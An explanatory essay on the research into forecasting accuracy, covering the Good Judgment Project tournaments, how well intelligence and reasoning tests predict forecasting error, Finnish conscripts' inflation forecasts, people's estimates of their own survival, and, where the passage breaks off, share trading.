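In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a forecasting tournament between five university-based research groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won in both of the first two years. Tetlock had earlier asked political professionals to estimate the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid. Many of them were barely more accurate than simple statistical models, or even chance.

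Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed those two years in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015). The project recruited people through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Participants needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Almost two thirds had done some postgraduate study, 83% were men, and the average age was 36. The analysis covers the 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions.

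IARPA chose the 199 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt within two months, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. A question stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until it closed. They chose which questions to answer and tried 121 on average. The project paid them a fixed sum for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and published rankings of the best.

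The average Brier score was 0.30. Someone who spread the probability evenly over the options on every question would have scored 0.53, slightly more than 0.5 because some questions had more than two options. On 75% of days, people's current estimates favoured the eventual outcome, compared with 47% for pure guessing.

People who stuck to easy questions would get good Brier scores without being skilful. Mellers and colleagues therefore measured how many standard deviations each score was from the average score on the same question. Lower scores still mean more accurate forecasts, so a negative correlation between a test and these scores means that people who did better on the test tended to forecast more accurately.

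### Skill and luck

Some sceptics, including the writer Nassim Taleb, think the political world is so unpredictable that a good forecasting record mostly reflects luck, because the forecaster's preconceptions happened to match events for a while. If they are right, people who did well on some questions should do no better than others on the rest.

Mellers and colleagues tested this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that is close to 1 when different questions rank people in much the same order and close to 0 when they do not. It was 0.88. That doesn't mean one question reveals much about a forecaster. The reliability of an average over n questions is

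n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between people's scores on two questions. If n is 121, the number of questions people tried on average, an alpha of 0.88 implies that r is only about 0.06.

| Questions answered | Reliability of a forecaster's average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 121 | 0.88 |

Luck accounts for nearly all the differences between forecasters on a single question, but for little of them over a hundred questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future* by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, also says that it takes roughly 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

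To check whether early success lasted, the researchers also picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed. On average, these forecasters had tried about 15 of the 25. The two groups' performance differed by 0.54 standard deviations over the rest of the two years.

Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. If half of the variance in one year's scores were luck, the same people should average 1.2 the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, despite this expected decline. Their new teammates may have helped, which can't be ruled out because the project did not assign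 people to the elite teams at random. Mellers and colleagues left superforecasters out of their own analysis, but including them did not change the results.

The sceptics are right that beating random guessing shows little skill. If 85% of yes-or-no questions ended with no change, someone who knew only that, and always gave no change an 85% chance, would have an average score of 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, better than the volunteers' overall average of 0.30. So part of the stable skill could be a sensible habit of expecting little to happen, which would serve people less well in a turbulent year. But the same people tended to do well whatever the region, the type of question or the time it stayed open.

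The questions closed after a few months on average, so the results are also limited evidence about forecasting events five years away, where Tetlock's professionals had done badly. Over those few months, the results are hard to explain by luck, because their reliability of 0.88 is higher than that of many short psychological tests.

### What the reasoning tests predicted

Before the tournament, the volunteers took four short reasoning tests. One was a 12-item version of Raven's matrices. Two were versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. One item asks whether it follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals" that roses are flowers. It doesn't, although roses are flowers. The fourth test had three numerical problems. The volunteers also took a true-or-false quiz on current affairs each year and filled in questionnaires about how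 open they were to evidence against their own views.

| Measure | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test, original and extended | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| Numerical problems | −0.09 |
| The four reasoning tests combined | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge, two quizzes combined | −0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
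| Working in a team | −0.30 |

In about 57% of random pairs of these forecasters, the one with the higher Raven's score would be the more accurate.

The short Raven's test had a reliability of 0.71, and the forecasting record had a reliability of 0.88. Correcting for noise in both raises the size of the correlation from 0.23 to 0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29. For choosing forecasters with this test, the relevant figure is 0.25, which is corrected only for noise in the forecasting record.

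The numerical problems were too easy. Between 86% and 93% of people solved each one, and the problems' reliability was 0.11. Correcting their correlation of −0.09 in the same way would also give −0.29, but a correction that triples a correlation isn't much to rely on. The test was too poor to show whether skill with numbers matters.

All the volunteers had degrees and had chosen to spend their free time on world affairs. On the short Raven's test they averaged 8.6 out of 12, compared with 7.1 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto, and on the original Cognitive Reflection Test they did about as well as students at MIT. Their narrower range of ability has therefore probably weakened the correlation. The usual correction for range restriction would raise it from 0.29 to about 0.35 if the standard deviation of the volunteers' IQs were 12, instead of the general population's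 15, and to about 0.41 if it were 10. These spreads are guesses, and the correction is only approximate here because the project selected people on education and interest, not on test scores.

Political knowledge predicted accuracy as well as reasoning did, and scores on the knowledge quizzes correlated only 0.05 and 0.08 with scores on Raven's, a reasoning test. A reasoning test can't measure whether someone knows how the United Nations works, for instance, and a forecaster who does know will not take headlines about majority support for a Palestinian state as a sign that a vote is near.

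### The link with Raven's weakens

Mellers and colleagues tested whether practice makes intelligence matter less. The forecasters had plenty of practice and got a score whenever a question closed. Raven's scores correlated −0.22 with error on the first 50 questions and −0.10 on the last 50, so the share of variance that the test predicted fell from about 5% to 1%. The difference was statistically significant, and it also appeared when the researchers compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions.

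One reading is that practice narrows the gap between forecasters. Someone who reasons well may see at once that a forecast should start from how often similar events happen, while others need a year of bad scores to learn it. Once most people know this, reasoning ability gives less of an advantage. Mellers and colleagues consider this plausible, at least among people of above-average ability.

Other explanations also fit. The last 50 questions may have depended more on following the news and less on reasoning than the earlier ones did. Some volunteers may also have lost interest, and the wider differences in effort would have made test scores predict accuracy less well even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the late questions to newcomers as well. If Raven's predicted the newcomers' accuracy as well as it had predicted the veterans' at the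 start, practice would be the likely cause.

Later years of the tournament give the practice explanation only mixed support. Cognitive ability still predicted accuracy in all four years, and returning forecasters did not significantly outperform newcomers from prior participation alone. The fall in correlation from 0.22 to 0.10 within one group is therefore weak evidence that ability generally matters less with practice, especially as the link between ability and job performance seems not to fade with experience.

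### Teams, training and second thoughts

Working in a team correlated more strongly with accuracy than any test score did. The project assigned people to teams and training at random, so the correlations for teamwork and training, unlike those for the tests, are good evidence of cause and effect. Teams had about 15 members, who shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. If about half of the forecasters were in teams, a correlation of −0.30 means that team members were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate. Raven's scores alone would predict a gap that large only between people about 2.7 standard deviations apart on the test.

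The training taught people, among other things, to look for a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. It had carried out two tests in the 63 months since October 2006, and at that rate the chance of a test in any 12 weeks is about 9%. No test took place, so a forecast of 9% would have scored 0.016.

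When Mellers and colleagues put test scores, training and teams into one regression, intelligence and political knowledge still added to the prediction, with standardised weights of −0.18 and −0.15, but open-minded thinking no longer did. They then added measures of what people did during the tournament.

| Information used to predict accuracy | Multiple correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
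| Reasoning, political knowledge and open-mindedness | 0.31 | 10% |
| Training and teams | 0.34 | 12% |
| Revising forecasts and time spent on them | 0.54 | 29% |
| All of these | 0.64 | 41% |

The researchers fitted these models to the same people whose accuracy they predicted, so the figures would be somewhat lower for new forecasters.

The best single predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts, which correlated −0.49 with error. The average forecaster made only 1.58 predictions per question, so even a little revising set someone apart. People with higher intelligence scores revised more often, and this accounted for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy.

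Some of the benefit of revising comes from the way the project scored people, which rewarded keeping up with the news. That is a useful skill for a forecaster, but a different one from predicting events further ahead. If two forecasters both put 60% on an event that later happens, each forecast scores 0.32. If one of them changes to 95% shortly before the deadline, when the news has made the outcome nearly certain, the new forecast scores 0.005. That person's average is then 0.16, half the other's, although their first forecasts were equally good. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, revising no longer predicted accuracy, but intelligence, knowledge, teams and training still did.

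### When timing counts

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that the ordinary Brier score also rewards people for waiting. They propose weighting each day's error by how late it falls in the period when the question is open, and treating days without a forecast as if the person had given every outcome equal probability.

On a yes-or-no question that is open for four days, one person waits until day 4 and then puts 90% on the right answer. Another puts 70% on it for the first two days and 90% for the last two. The ordinary score, where lower is better, averages only the days on which a person had a forecast, so the late starter gets 0.02 and the early starter gets 0.10. If the days are instead weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each day without a forecast scores 0.5, the late starter gets (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.31 and the early starter gets (3 × 0.18 +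 7 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.07.

Schuler and colleagues applied the new formula to all four years of the tournament, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Training and working in ordinary teams were associated with better scores under the usual formula but not under the new one. The researchers suspect that training and teamwork take time, so people started forecasting later. This doesn't overturn the earlier experiment, because the two formulas reward different things. An agency that wants a good answer whenever a forecaster gives one would still benefit from teams, while one that needs an estimate from the first day might not. Superforecasters stood out under both formulas, and more so under the new one.

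In the same analysis, intelligence and personality seem to matter little. Schuler and colleagues related the scores to 29 variables, including tests of vocabulary and working memory. Most of the personal traits had associations between −0.06 and 0.05, or no statistically significant association. The researchers conclude that a person's past record is the best guide.

That result is consistent with the −0.23 for Raven's. Schuler and colleagues analysed scores on single questions, which are mostly luck, while Mellers and colleagues averaged each person's scores over many questions. With the reliabilities calculated above, a trait that correlates 0.23 with an average over 121 questions should correlate about 0.23 × √(0.06 / 0.88) = 0.06 with a score on one question.

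### Test scores against a track record

A forecaster can take a test in an hour but needs months to build a track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied how long test scores remain a better guide to accuracy than the track record. They used data from a later IARPA tournament, in which 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions during 2018. Here a positive correlation means that people with higher scores were more accurate.

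A combined measure of intelligence correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on the scoring method, nearly the same as in the Good Judgment Project. The Cognitive Reflection Test predicted accuracy best this time, at 0.20 to 0.22, and the matrix test worst, at 0.10 to 0.15. The matrix test's reliability was only 0.56, which partly explains its low correlation. Together, tests, questionnaires, age, sex and education accounted for 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education contributed 44% of that 14%, and intelligence contributed 21%, or about 3% of all the differences.

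People's accuracy on the first half of the questions correlated between 0.36 and 0.40 with their accuracy on the second half. These accuracy scores were noisier than those in the Good Judgment Project, partly because the analysis included anyone who had made five forecasts, while the earlier one required 30. Even so, accuracy on the first half predicted later accuracy better than intelligence did.

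The researchers then predicted accuracy on the last 108 questions, using what they would have known after 10 questions had closed, after 20, and so on up to 80. Test scores helped at the start, when no other information was available. Once 20 questions had closed, past performance contributed more to the predictions than the tests did. The most useful information about past performance was the number of forecasts people had made until 40 questions had closed, and their accuracy after that. After 80 questions, the full model accounted for between 34% and 57% of the differences in accuracy, depending on how carefully it allowed for the difficulty and timing of the questions.

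A second season, with 547 paid online workers, produced much the same pattern. Only 11% of them had a bachelor's degree, so they were far less selected than the earlier volunteers. Yet a shorter set of tests, together with age, sex and education, accounted for only 11% of the differences in their forecasting accuracy. That figure would probably have been larger if selection were the main reason for the weak link between test scores and accuracy among graduates, though the shorter tests may have lowered it.

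### A test made for forecasters

The tournaments mostly used general tests that happened to be available, and researchers have since tried to build a better one. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, describe a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in how accurately people forecast a wide range of events. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87, which would be remarkably high for an intelligence test. But the test includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tasks, so it partly uses people's forecasting to predict their forecasting. According to *Telling the Future*, an earlier version explained more than 60% of the variance, and its reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%. The reasoning tasks' share is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.63, still well above the 0.2 found in the tournaments.

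The reasoning tasks resemble parts of a forecaster's work. In one, people compare chances such as 9 in 100 and 1 in 10. Those who look only at the first numbers pick 9 in 100, though 1 in 10 is more likely, a mistake psychologists call denominator neglect. Other tasks measure how well people take account of base rates (how often something happens in general) and how well they revise a probability by the right amount when evidence arrives.

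That last skill is called Bayesian reasoning, after the theorem that gives the right amount to change a probability. In a classic problem, one bag of chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random, draws four chips, putting each back before the next draw, and gets three reds and a blue. Each red multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 0.7 / 0.3, and each blue divides them by the same amount. The odds are (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%. Forecasters do something similar, with rougher numbers, when a general defects or a poll shifts.

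Sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of general intelligence (g). This suggests that good forecasting takes something IQ tests miss, but it isn't proof, because traditional tests measure g imperfectly. If only g affected accuracy, with a correlation of 0.6, and a matrix test and a Bayesian test each correlated 0.75 with g, then each test alone would predict 20% of the variance in accuracy and both together would predict 26%. The Bayesian test would improve the prediction only because it was a second imperfect measure of g. The training experiment in the Good Judgment Project is better evidence that such skills matter in their own right, since teaching people about comparison classes and related principles made them more accurate.

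### Why these correlations are so much higher

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used data from the same project to find out which reasoning tests are worth the time. They studied 170 people recruited on Facebook and then another 1,194. Participants received 20 scores from tests that included Raven-like matrices, number series, vocabulary, Bayesian reasoning and denominator neglect. They also forecast quantities from economics, politics and entertainment, 15 in the smaller study and 36 in the larger.

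Participants forecast quantities rather than the probabilities of events. For each quantity, they gave several values, such as one they thought it had a 25% chance of falling below. The further these values were from the actual figure, the higher the error score. A single measure of ability based on all the tests correlated −0.71 with this error in the smaller study and −0.67 in the larger one. A plain average of the standardised test scores correlated almost as strongly, at −0.70 in the smaller study, so the strong link did not depend on an elaborate model.

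The gap between −0.7 and the tournaments' −0.2 probably has several causes. The battery took about 103 minutes, so it measured ability more reliably than a few short tests. People recruited on Facebook probably varied more in ability than volunteers with degrees. Everyone did the same kind of task in a survey, without teams, rankings or months of following the news, so fewer other factors could make their results differ. Extending a series of figures into the future is also more like a number series test than judging whether a government will fall is.

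Careless participants may also have strengthened the correlation, as low effort did in Sorjonen and colleagues' simulation of IQ and creativity scores. Tournament volunteers had little reason to be careless, and Mellers and colleagues analyzed only those who had kept forecasting for two years. A reasonable reading is that −0.7 describes the link between general reasoning and quick numerical forecasts among ordinary people, while −0.2 describes the link between short tests and months of political forecasting among educated enthusiasts.

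Merkle and colleagues found that matrices, denominator neglect and Bayesian reasoning were among the most informative tests. The matrices took about 11 minutes, while the denominator neglect tasks took two or three minutes each. In the smaller study, a 17-minute selection of tests still correlated −0.61 with forecasting error. Denominator neglect correlated 0.58 with the matrices, so the tasks that seem specific to forecasting overlap a good deal with fluid intelligence.

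Nearly all the tests were better at distinguishing among people of below-average ability than among people of above-average ability. *Telling the Future* describes the same weakness in the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which identifies the worst forecasters more reliably than the best. The top fifth of scorers on the newest version were about as accurate as superforecasters from earlier tournaments. But only two thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile, so an agency that hired only from the top quarter would have rejected about a third of them.

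## Forecasting one's own lifespan and next year's inflation

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were volunteers with degrees, but surveys put similar questions to ordinary people, such as how likely they are to live to 85 or how fast prices will rise next year. People with higher test scores answer more accurately, largely because fewer of them give wildly wrong answers. But even the highest scorers predict inflation no better than someone who always says prices will stay the same.

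### The test that Finnish conscripts take

Finland drafts its men, and nearly all who serve do so in the military. In their first weeks, at about 19 or 20, they answer 120 questions on mathematics, language and visual logic. The Finnish Defence Forces combine the three parts into one score and report it as a stanine, from 1 (an IQ below about 74) to 9 (above about 126). High scorers can become candidates for officer training, so the men have a reason to try hard.

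Most samples in this field are students or volunteers, while this test covers most of the men in a country. The men also take it years before anyone asks them for a forecast. It provides no data on women.

D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *IQ, Expectations, and Choice*, linked the IQ scores of men tested between 1982 and 2001 to a telephone survey by Statistics Finland. Each month, the agency asks roughly 1,500 people by what percentage they expect consumer prices to change over the next twelve months. Answers can range from −100 to 100.

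### Forecast errors from the lowest stanine to the highest

For 2001 to 2015, the researchers compared each forecast with the inflation rate twelve months later and averaged the absolute errors. The average error was 4.3 percentage points in the lowest stanine and fell steadily to about 2 points in the highest. Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the scale, and men in the middle stanine missed by about 0.6 points more than men in the highest.

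Actual inflation averaged 1.66% and was rarely below zero, so a man who always predicted no change in prices would have missed by a little over 1.66 points on average. The top stanine's average error was slightly larger.

Figures from a 2020 presentation by D'Acunto and colleagues show that the average forecast hardly differed between the middle and the top of the IQ scale, but the spread of the answers did.

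| Stanine | Forecasts | Average forecast | Standard deviation of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 928 | 3.5% | 8.7 points |
| 3 | 2,860 | 2.6% | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 9,528 | 2.4% | 4.7 points |
| 7 | 6,030 | 2.3% | 3.5 points |
| 9 | 2,688 | 2.3% | 3.3 points |

In the lowest stanine, 20% of men forecast inflation above 5% or below −5%, which D'Acunto and colleagues count as implausible, compared with 7% in the highest stanine. The share who answered with a multiple of five, a common sign of guessing, fell from 65% in the lowest stanine to 35% in the highest.

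These wild answers could produce nearly the whole difference in accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that in both groups every plausible forecast missed by 1.3 points and every implausible one by 15. The average error would be 0.80 × 1.3 + 0.20 × 15 = 4.0 points in the lowest stanine and 0.93 × 1.3 + 0.07 × 15 = 2.3 points in the highest, close to the real figures. So among people who gave plausible forecasts, high scorers may have known no more about inflation than low scorers.

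### What remains after controls

Men with higher scores tend to have more education and higher pay, which might explain their better forecasts. D'Acunto and colleagues compared men in stanines 6 to 9 with men in stanines 1 to 5 and found that the higher group's errors were 0.24 points smaller after allowing for age, income, education, employment, family and place of residence. Income is an unlikely explanation because it correlated only 0.15 with the test scores, and men with higher incomes did not forecast better.

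The gap of 0.24 points between the upper and lower halves is much smaller than the 2.3 points between the top and bottom stanines, because few men are at either extreme. According to the published paper's summary, high-IQ men make errors 50% lower than other men, which fits a comparison of the top and bottom stanines but not of the two halves. Judging by the spread of the forecasts, the errors had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the gap between the halves is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.05. That is roughly what the tournament results imply for a single question, where luck accounts for most of the differences between people.

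Low scorers seem to have declined the survey more often, since the lowest stanine made about 2% of the forecasts instead of the expected 4%. If the men who declined were the least informed, the true gap is larger.

The mathematical and verbal parts of the test predicted accuracy about equally well. The visual part, which resembles Raven's matrices, added almost no predictive power beyond the other two. The link between scores and accuracy was about half as strong among men with college degrees, and among men with degrees in subjects such as economics or business. Knowing some economics may partly make up for a lower score, though men who choose to study economics could also have already been more interested in inflation.

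### Why low scorers miss by more

The Finnish survey could not show why the errors differed, so D'Acunto and colleagues recruited 1,000 Americans online in 2019 and gave them several tasks. They measured ability with a short test of seven puzzles and counted anyone who solved at least five as a high scorer.

High scorers knew slightly more about inflation, answering an average of 4.8 out of six true-or-false questions correctly, against 4.1 for low scorers. Low scorers more often connected inflation with concrete words such as "gas" and "Amazon", and high scorers with abstract ones such as "wages". Someone who thinks of inflation as the price of petrol may forecast a big jump after an expensive fill-up.

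Another task had nothing to do with economics. Participants saw 40 values of a random series and then forecast the next 15, one at a time. Each value followed the rule

next value = 0.9 × current value + random shock

The best forecast is therefore 0.9 times the current value, or 18 if the series is at 20. The shocks had a standard deviation of 5 in the calm series and 20 in the volatile one. High scorers were clearly better on the calm series, but on the volatile one everybody made large errors and the gap shrank. If the shocks follow a bell curve, even a perfect forecaster misses by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, which is 4 points on the calm series and 16 on the volatile one, so skill makes little difference on the volatile series.

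These comparisons are observational, so they can't establish which difference matters most. Still, they suggest that low scorers' trouble is partly with forecasting in general, not just inflation. Comerford (2025) reports a compatible result in *Cognitive reflection, arithmetic ability and financial literacy independently predict both inflation expectations*, finding that each of these abilities separately predicts forecast accuracy.

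Scores also predicted whether men's inflation forecasts were linked to their views on spending. Among high scorers, those who expected inflation to rise were about 4% more likely to say it was a good time to buy expensive goods, which makes sense if prices are about to go up. There was no such link among low scorers, even when their forecasts were accurate.

### High scorers overreact to news

Between 1995 and 1999, participants in the Finnish survey had three interviews each, six months apart. High scorers' forecasts were more consistent. The slope linking a man's forecast to his forecast six months earlier was 0.28 among high scorers and 0.03 among low scorers.

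The researchers then asked whether people change their forecasts by too much or too little when they hear news. They used the equation

actual inflation − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If people revise by the right amount, b is zero, because the size of a revision doesn't predict the error that follows. If b is negative, people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far. Among high scorers, b was −0.76. If a is zero and one of them raises his forecast from 2% to 3%, actual inflation would average 3 − 0.76 = 2.24%, so he should have raised it by only about a quarter of a point.

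Among low scorers b was −0.52, which may reflect only random error in their forecasts rather than a milder overreaction. Suppose a person's two forecasts each equal the true rate plus their own random error, and the errors are typically the same size. The error in the new forecast raises the revision and lowers the left side of the equation by the same amount, while the error in the old forecast affects only the revision. That alone makes b equal to −0.5. The high scorers' b was clearly more negative than this.

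D'Acunto and colleagues conclude that high scorers revise their expectations in the right direction but too far, and that no standard theory describes how low scorers form theirs. According to earlier research they cite, professional forecasters also overreact to economic news, so following the news closely evidently doesn't prevent this.

### The chance of reaching 75 or 85

Unlike inflation, lifespan varies from person to person, and people should know something about their own health that others don't. *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (Dawson, 2025) uses a long-running survey of English people over 50. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked them to estimate their per cent chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared the answers of 3,946 people with official life tables, which use death rates to give the probability that a person of a given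 age and sex will live that long.

The average error was about 18 percentage points. Someone with a 70% chance of survival in the life table would typically have said something like 52% or 88%. On average, people were too pessimistic, which fits a pattern in *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs* (2020), where people aged 50 to 70 underestimate their chances and people over 75 overestimate them.

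A smoker with a weak heart has good reason to give an answer below the table's figure. Dawson therefore estimated how far answers typically depart from the table for people with a given lifestyle, health and parents' lifespans, and counted only the remaining difference as error. Smokers' answers were about 6 points lower relative to the table than non-smokers' answers. If the table's figure is 70% and an otherwise average smoker answers 60%, about 4 of the 10 points count as error. But the adjustment is based on smokers' beliefs about their risk rather than the actual effect of smoking. If smokers underrate the danger, one who correctly answers 50% gets a larger error than one who answers 64%.

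According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), the lowest 2.5% of people by IQ made forecasting errors more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5%. ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* reports errors of 26 and 12 points for people two standard deviations below and above average. These estimates come from a statistical model that uses genetic data. When Dawson used the test scores directly, each extra standard deviation of IQ was associated with errors only about 8% to 12% smaller, depending on the analysis. At 10% per standard deviation, the low and high groups would have errors of about 22 and 15 points, a ratio of about 1.5.

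Low scorers erred in both directions, and their answers varied more from one interview to the next. Dawson told Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, that he had expected them to be too optimistic. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) had compared 36,312 Britons' financial expectations with what then happened to their finances, and found that low scorers were too optimistic.

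The ability tests are weaker than the Finnish one. They were twelve short tasks, such as memorising a list of words, continuing a number series and repeatedly subtracting seven. Some can detect mental decline but can't distinguish between healthy people. Nearly everyone could count backwards, and people named 4.8 out of 5 objects on average. The participants were 67 years old on average, so a low score may reflect lifelong ability, ageing or illness. Memory loss or tiredness on the day could lower the score and also make the forecasts erratic.

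### Genetic variants as a natural experiment

Dawson tried to get around such problems with Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. Each parent has two copies of almost every gene and passes on one at random. Researchers add up the many variants that are each associated with a slightly higher or lower IQ to give each person a polygenic score. Neither illness nor schooling can change this score, because it is fixed at conception. If people with higher scores forecast better, poor health in old age can't have caused the difference in scores.

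The estimate of IQ's effect is a ratio:

effect of IQ = (difference in forecast error per unit of polygenic score) / (difference in IQ per unit of polygenic score)

Suppose people one standard deviation higher on the polygenic score have IQs 0.2 standard deviations higher and errors 4% smaller. Raising IQ by one standard deviation should then make errors 4% / 0.2 = 20% smaller. Dawson's estimate was nearly 20%.

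The method assumes that the variants affect forecasts only through IQ, but they may also affect health, patience or interest in planning. If one of the four percentage points in the example came through another route, the true effect of IQ would be 3% / 0.2 = 15% instead of 20%, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies any such error by five.

Genetic differences are close to random between siblings, who draw from the same parents' genes, but not between strangers, because parents who pass on variants linked to high IQ also tend to provide more educated homes. Dawson partly dealt with this by adjusting for ancestry and for the parents' education and occupation, but comparing siblings would be a stronger test.

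The genetic estimate was about twice as large as the one from test scores. Random error in the tests could explain the gap, since it shrinks the test-score estimate but not the genetic one. But the tests' reliability would have to be only about 0.5 to halve the estimate, which seems low for twelve tasks that many people took more than once. Some of the extra effect may therefore come from genetic variants that improve forecasts without raising IQ. Dolan notes that the method can't prove causation beyond all doubt. The results make it likely that ability has some effect on these forecasts, but the claim that errors at the bottom are more than twice as large as at the top depends on the genetic estimate, which is less certain.

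### Life tables and actual deaths

A person's estimate of their own chance of survival can differ from a life table and still be accurate. A man with heart failure who gives himself a 10% chance of reaching 80 may be right when the table gives 60%. *Who can predict their own Demise?* (Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about people whose estimates are higher than the table's, who may be healthier than average. Someone who recited the table would get an excellent score for agreeing with it without knowing anything about their own prospects.

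The same team, Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2017), later checked forecasts against deaths. In 1992, 6,758 Americans aged 54 to 65 had estimated their chance of living to 75. Their average estimate was 64%. By 2014, the researchers could establish who had reached that age, and 73% had.

The respondents' average Brier score was 0.259 on the halved scale, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. If everyone had answered 50%, the score would have been 0.25. If everyone had given the true survival rate of 73%, it would have been 0.198, though nobody could have known that rate in 1992. People did know something about their own chances, but the noise in their answers outweighed this knowledge. When one person who reached 75 was paired with one who didn't, the survivor had given the higher chance about 58% of the time.

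A later version of *Who can predict their own demise?* adds that life tables based only on age and sex predicted survival better than people's own forecasts did. This partly justifies Dawson's method, because for most people an answer far from the table is more likely to be wrong than well informed.

People in the lowest quarter on a test of memory and mental functioning made the least accurate forecasts and were the most likely to say they had no chance of reaching 75. Among men, 10% of the lowest quarter said this, compared with 3% of the highest quarter. Among women, the figures were 16% and 5%. Someone who says 0% and survives to 75 gets a Brier score of 1, four times the score for answering 50%.

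Some of these answers may come from trouble with percentages rather than false beliefs. In the 2015 version, accuracy differed more between people with good and poor numerical skills than between people with high and low scores on the general cognitive test. Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, also argues that people distort their beliefs when translating them into percentages. When Dawson accounted for answers of 0%, 50% and 100%, the link with IQ weakened but did not disappear.

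Part of the accuracy gap also has nothing to do with skill, because it is harder to predict whether people will live to 75 when they could easily die before or after that age. The figures for men with different levels of education show how much this matters.

| Men's education | Share who reached 75 | Brier score of own forecasts | Brier score if all had given their group's survival rate | Own forecasts worse by |
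|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 61% | 0.312 | 0.238 | 31% |
| Finished high school | 68% | 0.269 | 0.219 | 23% |
| Some college | 69% | 0.272 | 0.216 | 26% |
| College degree | 79% | 0.217 | 0.169 | 28% |

College graduates had the best forecast scores, but mostly because they lived longer. Relative to what was possible for their group, they did about as badly as the other men. Comparing men by cognitive ability has the same problem, since 77% of those in the highest quarter reached 75, compared with 61% in the lowest.

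It is also unclear whether high scorers are better at foreseeing their own deaths. In their 2017 paper, Bago d'Uva and colleagues say that the least able groups' forecasts were better at separating those who would reach 75 from those who would not, but were less accurate overall because they were much noisier. Their 2015 analysis, which followed people from one interview to the next, had instead found that low scorers' forecasts were worse at predicting deaths.

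To avoid gross errors, people need only know roughly how fast prices usually rise or how long people usually live, and keep their forecasts close to that. Foreseeing a jump in inflation that most people miss, or an early death that the life table doesn't predict, requires seeing what others can't. The evidence that IQ helps ordinary people forecast is mostly about avoiding gross errors. Superforecasters, who were much more accurate than other well-informed volunteers, may come closer to seeing what others can't. Investors also need to do that to beat the market, because share prices already reflect other people's sensible guesses. The Finnish conscripts' scores are also useful for studying how they trade shares.

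## Trading shares

People with higher IQs earn slightly more on their shares, but luck accounts for almost all of the difference between investors' returns. Among Swedish men who owned shares, the correlation between cognitive ability and return was only about 0.02. In Finland, the shares that the highest-scoring men bought did better than other men's purchases for about a month, gaining roughly half a percent more.

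### Why share prices are hard to beat

An investor gains no advantage from sensible judgment alone, unlike someone forecasting inflation. If everyone who reads the news can tell that a company will do well, they buy its shares and push up the price until the shares are no longer a bargain. Someone who reaches the same conclusion a day later is right about the company but gains nothing. Economists call a market efficient if its prices already reflect what investors know.

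Investors as a group own all the shares, so before costs their average return is the market's return, and one investor can beat it only if others do worse. Ability therefore helps only if it exceeds that of the people on the other side of the trades.

*Strategic Sophistication and Trading Profits* (Angrisani, Cipriani and Guarino, 2022) uses a small market in which the information in a price can be calculated. Eight people trade a share for ten periods. In each period the share pays a dividend of 50 or 150 with equal probability, and after the last period it is worth nothing. Before trading starts, each person privately sees a blue or a red ball. Six of the eight see a blue ball if the coming dividend is 150, and six see a red one if it is 50, so each person's ball indicates the correct dividend 75% of the time.

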